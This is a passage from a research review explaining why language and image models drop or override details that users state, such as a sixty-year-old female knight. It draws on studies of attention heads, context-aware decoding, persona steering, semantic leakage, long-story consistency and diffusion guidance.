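Some researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce these shifts. They have mostly studied attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. A model contains hundreds or thousands of these heads, arranged in layers.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired every country with every wrong capital to make 62,992 prompts. They calculated how much each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 attention heads raised the score of the true capital relative to the false one. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the true capital. Multiplying part of that head's computation by a negative number raised the share of answers giving the false capital from 26% to 86% and cut the share giving the true capital from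 43% to 4%.

Pushing the model toward the stored answer was much harder, and the best attempt raised that answer's share only to about 50%. The head was also specialised for geography. When Yu and colleagues made the same adjustment on a broader set of facts, both true and false answers became less common, and more of the output was invalid. The adjustment worked for capitals, but it would be little help with character types such as knights.

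Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, described a competition in language models between recalling a fact and copying from the prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, copied the false answer about 95% of the time. Two of its attention heads suppress the copied word, so strengthening their attention to the false answer raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

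Turning the second sentence into a question had about the same effect, raising true answers to 50% without any change to the network. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether the larger model spreads this computation over more heads or their method missed the important ones.

Other studies also find that heads matter, but they differ on how clearly the heads' roles are separated. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the finding that changing the strength of heads changes the balance between true and false answers. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) shifted the balance in both directions by removing selected heads. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that one component can contribute to both recall and copying, and Fouilhé and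 colleagues note that heads in that study could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked instead for a single direction in the model's internal state that controls the choice. A direction here is a particular weighted combination of the thousands of numbers in that state. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B:

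1. They wrote prompts with a false statement, a question and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. A model had to answer correctly under both instructions to get credit.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 2,048 examples so that it followed these instructions reliably.
3. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied internal values from one run into the other. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.
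4. They searched the state after layer 16 for one direction along which a swap would have the same effect.
5. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along that direction by hand, to 6 for the statement and −6 for stored knowledge.

With the value set by hand, the fine-tuned model answered both versions correctly 83% of the time, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in the instruction-tuned model without the extra training, which answered both versions correctly 73% of the time. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

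This is stronger evidence for a general control than a head that specialises in geography would be. The direction also worked on arithmetic, where the statement might say that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question might ask for (5 + 1)/2. But models did better when the prompt contained the final answer and they only had to copy it. When a model writes a character in a story, copying the word "sixty" is easier than working out what follows from it.

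### Context-aware decoding

A program can also strengthen the prompt without finding any particular component. *Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, runs the model twice for each token, once with the context and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference. If $c$ is the context, $x$ the rest of the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the text so far, the new probabilities for the next token $y_t$ are

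$$\operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\operatorname{logit}(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})-\alpha\,\operatorname{logit}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. At $\alpha=0$ the formula gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the context more influence. Image generators use a very similar formula for guidance.

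Let $x$ be the request for a fairy tale about a knight and $c$ the sentence that states her age. Suppose the tale has reached "The knight's age was" and the next token can only be "sixty" or "twenty".

| Method | "sixty" | "twenty" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stated age | 2% | 98% |
| With the stated age | 29% | 71% |
| Context-aware decoding, $\alpha=0.5$ | 65% | 35% |
| Context-aware decoding, $\alpha=1$ | 89% | 11% |

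The difference between the two logits is the log odds of "sixty" against "twenty", which is −3.89 without the stated age and −0.90 with it. At $\alpha=1$ the new value is 2 × (−0.90) + 3.89 = 2.09, or odds of about 8 to 1. In the odds model, this is equivalent to counting the evidence twice, which raises the likelihood ratio from 20 to 400.

One test in the original study uses well-known proverbs, which are close to a genre convention. Each prompt asks for an unexpected ending, such as a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-13B followed the instruction 23.8% of the time, because the familiar phrase usually overrode it. The new method raised this to 57.1%, fixing fewer than half of the errors. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, went from 82.0% to 88.7%.

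Results on later models are worse. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested cases where the method should help, because the model's stored answer was wrong and the prompt supplied the right one. With it, Llama 3 8B's exact-match accuracy fell from 59.5% to 21.75%. The method exaggerates every difference between the two runs, including small differences in how likely the model is to stop writing. Llama 3 often gave the right answer but kept writing, Qwen 2.5 7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores.

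Jiang and colleagues propose adjusting the strength at every token, and sometimes moving back toward the stored answer. Moving back makes sense for factual questions with unreliable sources, but a detail stated in a story request isn't unreliable. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) measures how much the context changes each prediction and backs off when the change is small and the model is confident. This might suit fiction better, because most words in a fairy tale don't depend on the knight's age.

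Even when the formula works as intended, it could replace the default young knight with a default old woman. It boosts every token that "sixty" makes more likely, and these may include "grandmother", "frail" and "retired" as well as correct references to her age. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that running the model twice doubles the computation.

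### From one-word answers to a whole story

Following the prompt should in some ways be easier in fiction than in these tests. A model that answers "Warsaw" when the prompt says London is the capital of Poland may be correcting the user, as its training encourages, but a sixty-year-old knight contradicts no fact. Some evidence also suggests that newer models can rely heavily on the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about its stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction. A model that so often follows the prompt over facts it has learned may also follow a description of an unusual knight with little trouble.

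A capital comes up once, but a model must apply a character's age repeatedly, because it can affect how she climbs a tower, what she remembers and how strangers address her. If a tale has 30 places where her age matters and the model handles each correctly 98% of the time, only about 55% of such tales will be right throughout, assuming the errors are independent.

The errors are probably not independent, because each sentence the model writes influences the later ones. An early mention of her grey hair may reinforce the knight's stated age, just as repeating a false capital reinforces that answer. An early slip that makes her young could lead the model to keep describing her that way. The experiments on capitals make both outcomes plausible but don't show which is more common.

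The measurements are also difficult to extend to stories. Du and colleagues used only the next token, and the targeted persuasion score needs a finite list of possible answers, but a story can show that its knight is sixty in too many ways to list. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping free-form responses by meaning into a limited number of categories. Someone would then have to decide whether a sentence about the knight's stiff knees belongs under "sixty" or under a stereotype of old age.

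*Stories in Space* (2026) uses a model's internal state to estimate how strongly the model represents concepts such as happiness and sadness as a story unfolds. Steering changed these estimates over the course of the text, but it also affected untargeted concepts. Steering for sadness, for example, changed the estimate for anger. Age may be no easier to isolate, so steering toward "sixty" could also make the knight frail.

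## Written characters that drift from their descriptions

A character description gives a model several traits at once, and some may make others unlikely. Researchers have tested how well models keep to such descriptions using political opinions, villains, riddles and long stories. No published study appears to have tested genre directly by putting the same character into a fairy tale, a thriller and a domestic drama, and counting how often the model kept to the description in each. Most of the evidence therefore comes from similar cases, which show models following expectations instead of descriptions, or gradually losing track of descriptions, but not that genre was the cause.

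### Characters with unexpected opinions

The best-known measurement comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024). It studies *incongruous personas*, descriptions in which one trait makes another less likely among real people, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. Such people are common. In a Pew Research Center survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

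Each persona combined an opinion with a group from one of three pairs: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, or men and women. For each pair, the researchers chose 20 opinions on which the two groups differed most in Pew surveys, so each opinion suited one group and went against the other. Seven models wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or its opposite. Its judgements agreed well with human raters' on a sample of 1,200 statements (a kappa of 0.81). The table gives the average share of statements that supported the requested opinion.

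| Topic | Opinion only, no group | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion untypical of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the three topics, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward incongruous personas, so users were less likely to get the opinion they asked for. The models expressed the opinions about equally well whether the persona had no group or a matching one, so the conflict itself seems to cause the drop. In politics, adding a conflicting group cut the odds of a correct statement from about 11:1 to about 3:1, so the models in effect treated "liberal" as evidence against an opinion stated in the prompt.

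The models sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical opinion in place of the stated one, which is direct evidence of overriding. However, the default came from a social stereotype, and the models wrote single statements, not stories. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of them, still fell from 100% to 83.5% in politics but had no gap for gender, and it wrote the least varied statements.

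The closest later study doesn't settle whether newer models have the same problem. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on Pew respondents' multiple-choice answers. Before any extra training, the models were at most 1.7 points less accurate for people whose answers were unusual for their group. In politics the gap was 5.6 points (17.9% against 12.3%).

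But these models saw only a short background, such as the person's ideology and income, and had to guess the answer. Failing to produce an unusual opinion isn't an override if the model was never given that opinion. The models' overall accuracy was about 28%, little better than chance with four options. All three had identical scores in politics, which suggests they gave the same answer to everyone.

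### Villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested characters from existing fiction. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model to act as a character and supplied a profile and a scene. A second language model then deducted points for anything that didn't fit the character's traits and added a small bonus for longer dialogues.

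Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline was between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models had trouble even with characters who were selfish but not villainous.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful and dishonest output. A model with this training might avoid writing lies and threats even for a fictional character. Another possibility is that the model follows convention and replaces the particular villain in the profile with a stock one.

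Some results support the safety explanation. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, and among villains "hypocritical" (3.55) and "deceitful" (3.54) had the highest penalties. Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place on a general chat leaderboard but came 16th out of 18 at playing villains, which Yi and colleagues link to its strong safety training.

The results for individual traits fit less well with a general reluctance to write bad behaviour. Higher numbers in this table mean worse performances.

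| Trait in the profile | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |
| Manipulative | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | none | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Arrogant | 3.02 | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Impulsive | 3.02 | 3.19 | 3.25 |

The models played loyal villains worse than cruel ones, even though loyalty is harmless. The convention explanation predicts this, because a loyal villain departs from the archetype. Manipulation caused little trouble in otherwise good characters, although only six of them had that trait. Violence didn't consistently cause problems either. The models did well with Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug in *Trainspotting* (a penalty of 1.29), and badly with Rat, a cruel and violent character in *The Way of Shadows* (3.86).

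The models also tended to make subtle villains openly hostile rather than soften them. In one scene, two ancient rulers are supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats, which replaced two particular schemers with a more obvious kind of villain.

The trait results weakly support convention, rather than a general reluctance to write evil, as the explanation. A narrower safety explanation is still possible, because training may discourage deception more than aggression, as Yi and colleagues suggest. Scheming may also be harder to write than rage. Neither main explanation accounts for the high penalty for loyalty in moral paragons (3.43). Every character also has several traits, so a loyal villain may lose points for something other than loyalty. Running the same characters through one model before and after safety training would better separate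 the explanations.

Moral RolePlay is direct evidence that models lose described traits in fiction, but only indirect evidence about archetypes, because most of its villains are fairly conventional.

### Details that spread too far

In an override, a stated detail has too little influence, but a detail can also have too much and affect unrelated parts of the text. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When they gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". In another example, a man who liked koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

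To measure leakage, they paired each prompt with a control that lacked the detail, such as "His favorite food is" with no mention of koalas. A program then checked which completion was closer in meaning to "koalas". The *leak rate* is the percentage of cases in which the completion of the prompt with the detail was closer, with ties counting as half. A model with no leakage would score 50%.

Across 109 prompts and 13 models, leak rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. These rates can overstate the share of completions that leaked. If leaked completions always score as more similar and the others do so half the time, a leak rate of 78% means that about 56% of completions leaked. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than the untuned versions. On one measure, Llama 3 8B's leak rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1% with instruction tuning.

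Leakage could cause some overrides, if the words "fairy tale" affect a story's ending the way "yellow" affected the man's job. The experiment is only analogous, however, because its prompts didn't specify the job or the food. In the knight's tale, the hearing aid might also leak into other details, producing a horse called Echo, a quest for a silent bell and a moral about learning to listen. That story would include the hearing aid but would be about hearing, when the user asked only for a knight who wears one.

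A low leak rate can mean that a model is ignoring the stated detail. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested small Qwen2.5 models on 720 prompts about colours. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had a leak rate of about 61%, compared with 77–80% for the three-billion-parameter model. But the smallest model often ignored the colour, for example by continuing with a tree in the yard whatever colour the house was. The measure also counts legitimate references as leakage, such as a later mention of "the green house".

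More recent work has found leakage in whole stories. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. The same model then had to pick which of two stories matched a given secret word. None of the stories contained the secret word, but Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 79%, compared with 50% by chance. When the secret was "violin", one story described a slender stringed instrument made of amber-coloured wood.

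The effect reversed when Holtzman and West gave the models a stronger instruction, to avoid every theme and image associated with the word. Most models then wrote conspicuously far from it. For "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety. Asking for a sixty-year-old knight who is "not frail" might similarly produce a woman who somersaults over the castle wall, though nobody seems to have tested this with character traits.

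A character's stated identity can also affect traits that the prompt doesn't specify. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, told four models to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender and to rate their emotional reactions to news headlines. In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models gave Black personas more negative emotions than white ones. The difference remained for headlines unrelated to race. The study tested ratings rather than fiction, but a model writing a story also has to fill in emotions that its prompt leaves open.

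### Familiar riddles and tales with a change

Well-known texts have unusually strong defaults, because a model may have seen the same words many times in training. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs 30 riddles from the internet with nearly identical versions that have no trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is explained by simply counting the days. A model that still brings up the horse is answering the original riddle instead of the altered one.

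Such answers can be hard to mark. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how familiar puzzles mislead models, two annotators repeatedly reworded questions to rule out loopholes and unexpected but valid readings. Altered riddles closely resemble overriding in fiction, because a plainly stated detail competes with a memorised pattern. However, the memorised riddle is one particular text, and a genre is a much looser pattern.

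*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to write a new ending for an altered story. In the original, a girl called Kimmy arrives in Paris, visits museums and goes shopping. In the altered version, her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. A human writer's ending had her parents planning the funeral, but a version of Olmo fine-tuned on example answers wrote that Kimmy and her classmates couldn't wait to see the museums, and that she was very excited.

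The fine-tuned model's ending repeats the original almost word for word. Another version of Olmo mentioned "the original ending" in its answer, so the prompt evidently included it. The fine-tuned model probably copied one part of its prompt and ignored another, rather than acting on a preference for happy endings.

The most direct evidence about genre comes from an older paper, *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023). It compared stories that a model generated from traditional fairy tales with stories generated from gender-swapped versions. The stories from traditional tales followed fairy-tale conventions more rigidly. Convention sometimes overrode the story, producing adjectives that suited a character's usual role but were wrong in context. This happened much less often with the gender-swapped tales. Reviewers also found conflicting logic in 46.7% of the stories from traditional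 tales and 13.3% of the others.

This suggests that a counter-stereotypical character can make a story less likely to follow its genre's conventions. If so, the knight's age and sex might make the wedding at the end slightly less likely. Judging by the published percentages, the sample was probably only about 30 stories of each kind, and the finding needs to be replicated with current models.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) provides weaker evidence from the same genre. It had models summarise about 200 fairy tales and used another model to look for continuity errors. That model found errors in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of the models tested. Retelling a tale evidently introduces contradictions, but the count doesn't distinguish errors that make a story more conventional from other errors.

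### The knight in a long story

Even if the model describes the knight correctly in the first paragraph, with grey hair, a stiff knee and a hearing aid, it may no longer write her as a sixty-year-old 8,000 words later. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often long stories contradict themselves. The researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000–10,000 words and used another model to find conflicting passages. In one of their examples, a girl known throughout her school for being extremely shy stands up and tells the class that she is its most amazing student.

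GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 0.11 detected errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and the weakest model in the study had 3.66. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the errors the researchers planted in a set of test stories. Two professional novelists found 17%, so most readers would probably miss many of these contradictions.

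Contradictions were most common around the middle of a story. When numbers didn't match, the original fact appeared 23% of the way through on average and the contradiction at 41%. In a 9,000-word story, that would put a knight's age at about word 2,100 and a different age at about word 3,700.

Li and colleagues also found that two Qwen models' uncertainty about the next token was 12–19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. This is weak evidence against genre as the main cause. A strong genre default should make a model assign a fairly high probability to the wrong detail, but the mistakes seem to have occurred where many continuations were plausible.

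The benchmark compares later passages with earlier ones, not with the user's request. If the knight is a young man throughout, the story counts as perfectly consistent, even if the user described someone else. The results are therefore direct evidence that characters drift in fiction, but only evidence by analogy that defaults override the details users state.

A detail can also fade without being contradicted. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models in long conversations and compared how they described their assigned personas with how strongly observers could see those personas in the text. The self-descriptions stayed stable, but strong and moderate traits became less visible. Similarly, a model might still give the knight's correct age when asked, even after it has stopped writing anything that depends on her age. When Chu and colleagues sorted about 400 errors from their own experiments,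 the most common type, at 36%, was a gradual return to generic answers as the conversation grew.

Some of the knight's traits probably last longer than others. Her grey hair can come up early and often, but her hearing aid matters mainly when somebody whispers or calls from a distance, so it could go unmentioned for many pages.

Her being unmarried at the end is perhaps the detail the model is most likely to get wrong. The tale may have no reason to mention it before the last page, and every ball, rescue and grateful prince makes a wedding more likely. If the model does end with a wedding, a checker that looks only for contradictions within the story will miss the error.

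### What users report

*AI FICTION IN THE WILD* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction. One user asked for more than 30 versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s, changing the magical object, the school and the plot across versions.

Repeated requests are not a reliable measure of failures. Gupta and colleagues argue that many users enjoy reading variations, and someone who adds a detail in the second prompt may have only just thought of it. To estimate how often models override stated details, researchers would have to compare each story with the request that produced it.

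User complaints are more specific, though they come from people who already had a problem with the tool. In *Stop Letting The AI Change Story Elements*, a discussion on the feedback site of the writing tool Sudowrite, several users say, mostly in posts from 2025, that the tool ignored their instructions. One had written about a family who were the first and only residents of a new community, but the tool kept giving them neighbours. The same user had specified a building with a single huge room, but the characters always went into "another room". Both errors replace a stated detail with what real places usually have, so they seem to come from ordinary expectations rather than genre.

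The user who started the discussion also said that Sudowrite wrote sexual scenes between characters of the same sex despite repeated instructions not to. This complaint doesn't fit even that pattern, because it is the opposite of what one would expect from most romance conventions. The user suspected that Sudowrite's own background instructions were the cause, because the underlying models did it less when used directly.

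The same user had already written more than 2,000 words of instructions. Longer descriptions may not help much. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more detailed descriptions made simulated people more alike, and that personas given only an age and a gender predicted behaviour better than elaborate customer profiles. That research simulated consumers and other populations, so it doesn't show whether cutting those 2,000 words would help a novelist.

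## How an image model can lose a detail between prompt and picture

Suppose a user asks for "a fairy-tale painting of an old knight and a young king". Both ages go against the archetypes, because fairy-tale knights are usually young and kings usually old. The model might paint two young men, leave one of the figures out, or produce a young knight and an old king. The last result would be hard to interpret, because the model could have either attached the ages to the wrong people or fallen back on its defaults. A detail can disappear or move at several points between the prompt and the picture.

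### The text encoder

Stable Diffusion and many other early diffusion models use the text encoder from CLIP. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through several layers that mix in information from other tokens. Each token can take in information only from the tokens before it. The embedding of "knight" can therefore include information from "old" but nothing about the king, while the embedding of "king" can include information from "young", "knight" and "old".

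CLIP is trained to match each picture in a large batch with its caption. A batch that contains an old knight and a young king will hardly ever also contain a young knight and an old king, so CLIP can usually find the right caption from its words alone, without using their order. As a result, it often treats a caption like an unordered bag of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that the embeddings do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and that a simple linear transformation of the text embeddings makes CLIP better at matching these pairings to pictures. The information about who is old may therefore survive the encoder, even if later stages use it poorly.

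Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, distinguish *concept loss*, where a requested object or attribute is missing, from *concept confusion*, where an attribute is applied to the wrong object or two objects merge. They checked 220 pictures made from prompts with two objects and an attribute for each. The second object in the prompt had many more missing and misplaced attributes.

Later words also had more diffuse embeddings, which lie closer to the average direction of all CLIP embeddings and so are less distinctive. When Hong and colleagues rotated the embeddings slightly toward that average, the rate of concept loss rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away cut the rate to 22.3%, and random rotations of the same size made almost no difference. If ages behave like the colours in their examples, such as a brown boat and a blue cat, the model is more likely to lose the king's youth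 than the knight's old age.

The encoder seems to attach attributes to their objects mostly in its first layer. When Hong and colleagues hid the attribute from the other tokens in that layer, concept loss rose by 58.5 percentage points, but hiding it in a middle layer added only 1 point. The first layer relies heavily on the distance between words. A correct pair, such as "old" and "knight", received more attention than an incorrect one about 97% of the time, but only 62–66% after the researchers controlled for distance (chance is 50%). So a prompt that puts the ages far from the nouns, such as "a knight and a king, one old and one young", is probably riskier, as well as being ambiguous.

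Newer image models often use a larger language model as the encoder. To measure the effect, Wang, Ge and colleagues trained 27 image models with the same pictures and design but different encoders or ways of using them (*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2025). GPT-4o then scored how well the models' images matched 1,600 prompts, with a maximum score of 1.

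| Text encoder | All prompts | Prompts with attributes | Prompts that tell similar things apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| T5-XXL | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer only | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B, average of all layers | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| bge-Gemma2, average of all layers | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The last column is closest to the knight and the king, and CLIP did worst there. CLIP's main weakness can't be that it processes text in one direction, because Mistral does too. CLIP was also at a disadvantage in this test because it is less than a tenth the size of the other encoders and accepts only 77 tokens, and the researchers had expanded the prompts. The result for Mistral's last layer shows that a better language model is not enough. The image model also needs information from the earlier layers.

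*CCG Diffusion* (2026) provides similar evidence. Adding text about where each object should go improved the pairing of colours with objects in both Sana (which uses Google's Gemma as its encoder) and Stable Diffusion (which uses CLIP), but the improvement was about three times as large in Sana. The encoder probably explains the difference, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

### Attention between words and picture

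The denoising network divides the unfinished picture into a grid of small patches. Through *cross-attention*, each patch takes in information from the prompt. The network computes a list of numbers $q_r$ for patch $r$ and another, $k_i$, for token $i$, both of length $d$. The weight of token $i$ in that patch is

$$a_{r,i}=\frac{\exp(q_r\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q_r\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}.$$

The patch then receives a mixture of information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. The weights add up to one, so more influence for one word means less for the others. These invented weights show how an age can move:

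| Patch | "old" | "knight" | "young" | "king" | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's face | 5% | 60% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| King's face | 25% | 5% | 5% | 55% | 10% |

Nothing in the formula restricts "old" to the knight. In this example, "old" has most of its influence on the king's face, so he may come out old. The word might instead affect nobody if its weight were low everywhere, or make both men old if its weight were high in both faces. The best safeguard against losing the detail is that the encoder has already mixed "old" into the embedding of "knight".

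Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) used maps of these weights in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* to examine failures that involve learned associations. For "a woman writing with a dart", the model drew a pen. Both words had weight around her hand, but "writing" had much more than "dart". In a picture of a howling wolf, "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth, although the prompt didn't mention a moon. The word "king" might likewise influence a patch where a white beard could go. The maps show where a word has influence but not what it contributes there, so they support this explanation without proving it.

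Some newer diffusion models process text and picture tokens together instead of using separate cross-attention, but they still lose details. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) tested two of the strongest open models, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, on prompts such as "a plastic horse under a glass raccoon", each with three to ten elements to check. The models got a nearly perfect score on only 12–19% of the prompts.

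Giving the model photographs of the people doesn't remove the problem either. In *MultiBind*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that take several reference photographs and a long prompt, and found that features such as expressions and poses could end up on the wrong person. Standard measures of how well a picture reproduces its references missed many of these errors.

### What the first steps settle

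Several studies have found that the broad layout of a picture settles early. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) found that a diffusion model's internal state contained the outline of the main object at the second denoising step and the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, while the picture still looked like noise. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that each word's attention map in Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a recognisable shape early in a run of 50 steps.

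Yu and Lu found when the layout settles in newer models. At each step, they calculated what the finished picture would look like if the model removed all the remaining noise at once, and used CLIP to score how well this prediction matched the prompt. The score rose steeply and then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. In a run of 50 steps, this is between the sixth and the eleventh. CLIP is poor at checking which attribute goes with which object, so these figures probably show when the knight and the king have appeared, not when their ages are final.

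An image model's later steps can't always correct a mistake made in the early ones. When Huberman and colleagues asked for "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first steps produced a night sky with a moon, and the later steps couldn't turn it into day. They got a daytime picture by starting with a dog and a bird and switching to the full prompt later, when the model could still change the animals but not the sky. Starting with a rat instead of a bird produced a sitting wolf with bat wings, because the early layout had no place for a flying animal.

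This kind of switching raised FLUX.1's average score on 100 difficult prompts from 44 to 62, on a scale from 20 to 100. Moving the switch by a step or two made little difference, but switching much too late changed only the image's fine details. The experiments support the idea that the model loses some details because it receives or uses them at the wrong stage.

Age affects both large and small shapes in a picture. If the first steps produce a broad, bearded man on a throne and a slim figure kneeling in front of him, later steps can smooth the king's skin and add wrinkles to the knight's face, but they probably can't change either man's build or posture. The picture could then technically match the prompt by putting an old face on a young man's body. A hearing aid is small enough to appear late, but it needs a visible ear, and there won't be one if the early steps give the knight a helmet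 that covers it.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most diffusion models use a setting that increases the influence of the prompt. In *classifier-free guidance*, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the combined estimate as

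$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)].$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one number in the picture the network estimates noise of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a difference of 0.10. At $w=1$ the result is 0.30, the same as the estimate with the prompt. At $w=7.5$, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

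Guidance usually makes pictures match their prompts better. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, changing its strength affected the match considerably, perhaps more than changing the text encoder. But the difference in the brackets comes from comparing the whole prompt with nothing, so standard guidance strengthens the stated age together with the words that work against it, including "fairy-tale", "knight" and "king". Context-aware decoding, a similar method for language models, can compare a prompt with and without one sentence and so strengthen only that sentence.

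A simplified calculation shows when this helps. In an idealised interpretation, guidance at scale $w$ makes a picture $x$ appear with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, which applies the prompt's effect on the odds $w$ times. Suppose that with an empty prompt the main figure is old 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). Let "fairy-tale" and "knight" together divide those odds by 10, and let "old" multiply them by 20. The whole prompt then doubles the odds, so raising $w$ makes an old figure more likely. If the encoder has weakened "old" so that it multiplies the odds only by 5, the whole prompt halves them, and raising $w$ makes an old figure less likely.

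| Guidance scale | Knight is old, full-strength "old" | Knight is old, weakened "old" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (prompt has no effect) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 67% | 3% |
| 7.5 | 98% | 0.1% |

These numbers are invented, and real models don't follow the formula exactly. In the calculation, stronger guidance helps only if the complete prompt makes old figures more common than an empty prompt does. If the genre words outweigh "old", raising the guidance scale will produce fewer old knights.

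Measurements of the gender that image models default to fit this account. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared low and high guidance using prompts for 25 occupations, each worded four ways with no gender stated. For occupations in which most American workers are men, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of the comparisons for FLUX.2 and 75.0% for Stable Diffusion 3. For occupations in which most are women, it increased the share of women in 39.6% of the comparisons for FLUX.2 and 70.8% for Stable Diffusion 3.

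The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the pictures the models associate with an empty prompt, which lean female. In FLUX.2 the crossover was at about 63% women, so an occupation that started below that level tended to become more male as guidance increased, even if women were the majority at first. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt toward men, the crossover fell to 50%, which is good evidence that the comparison with the empty prompt matters.

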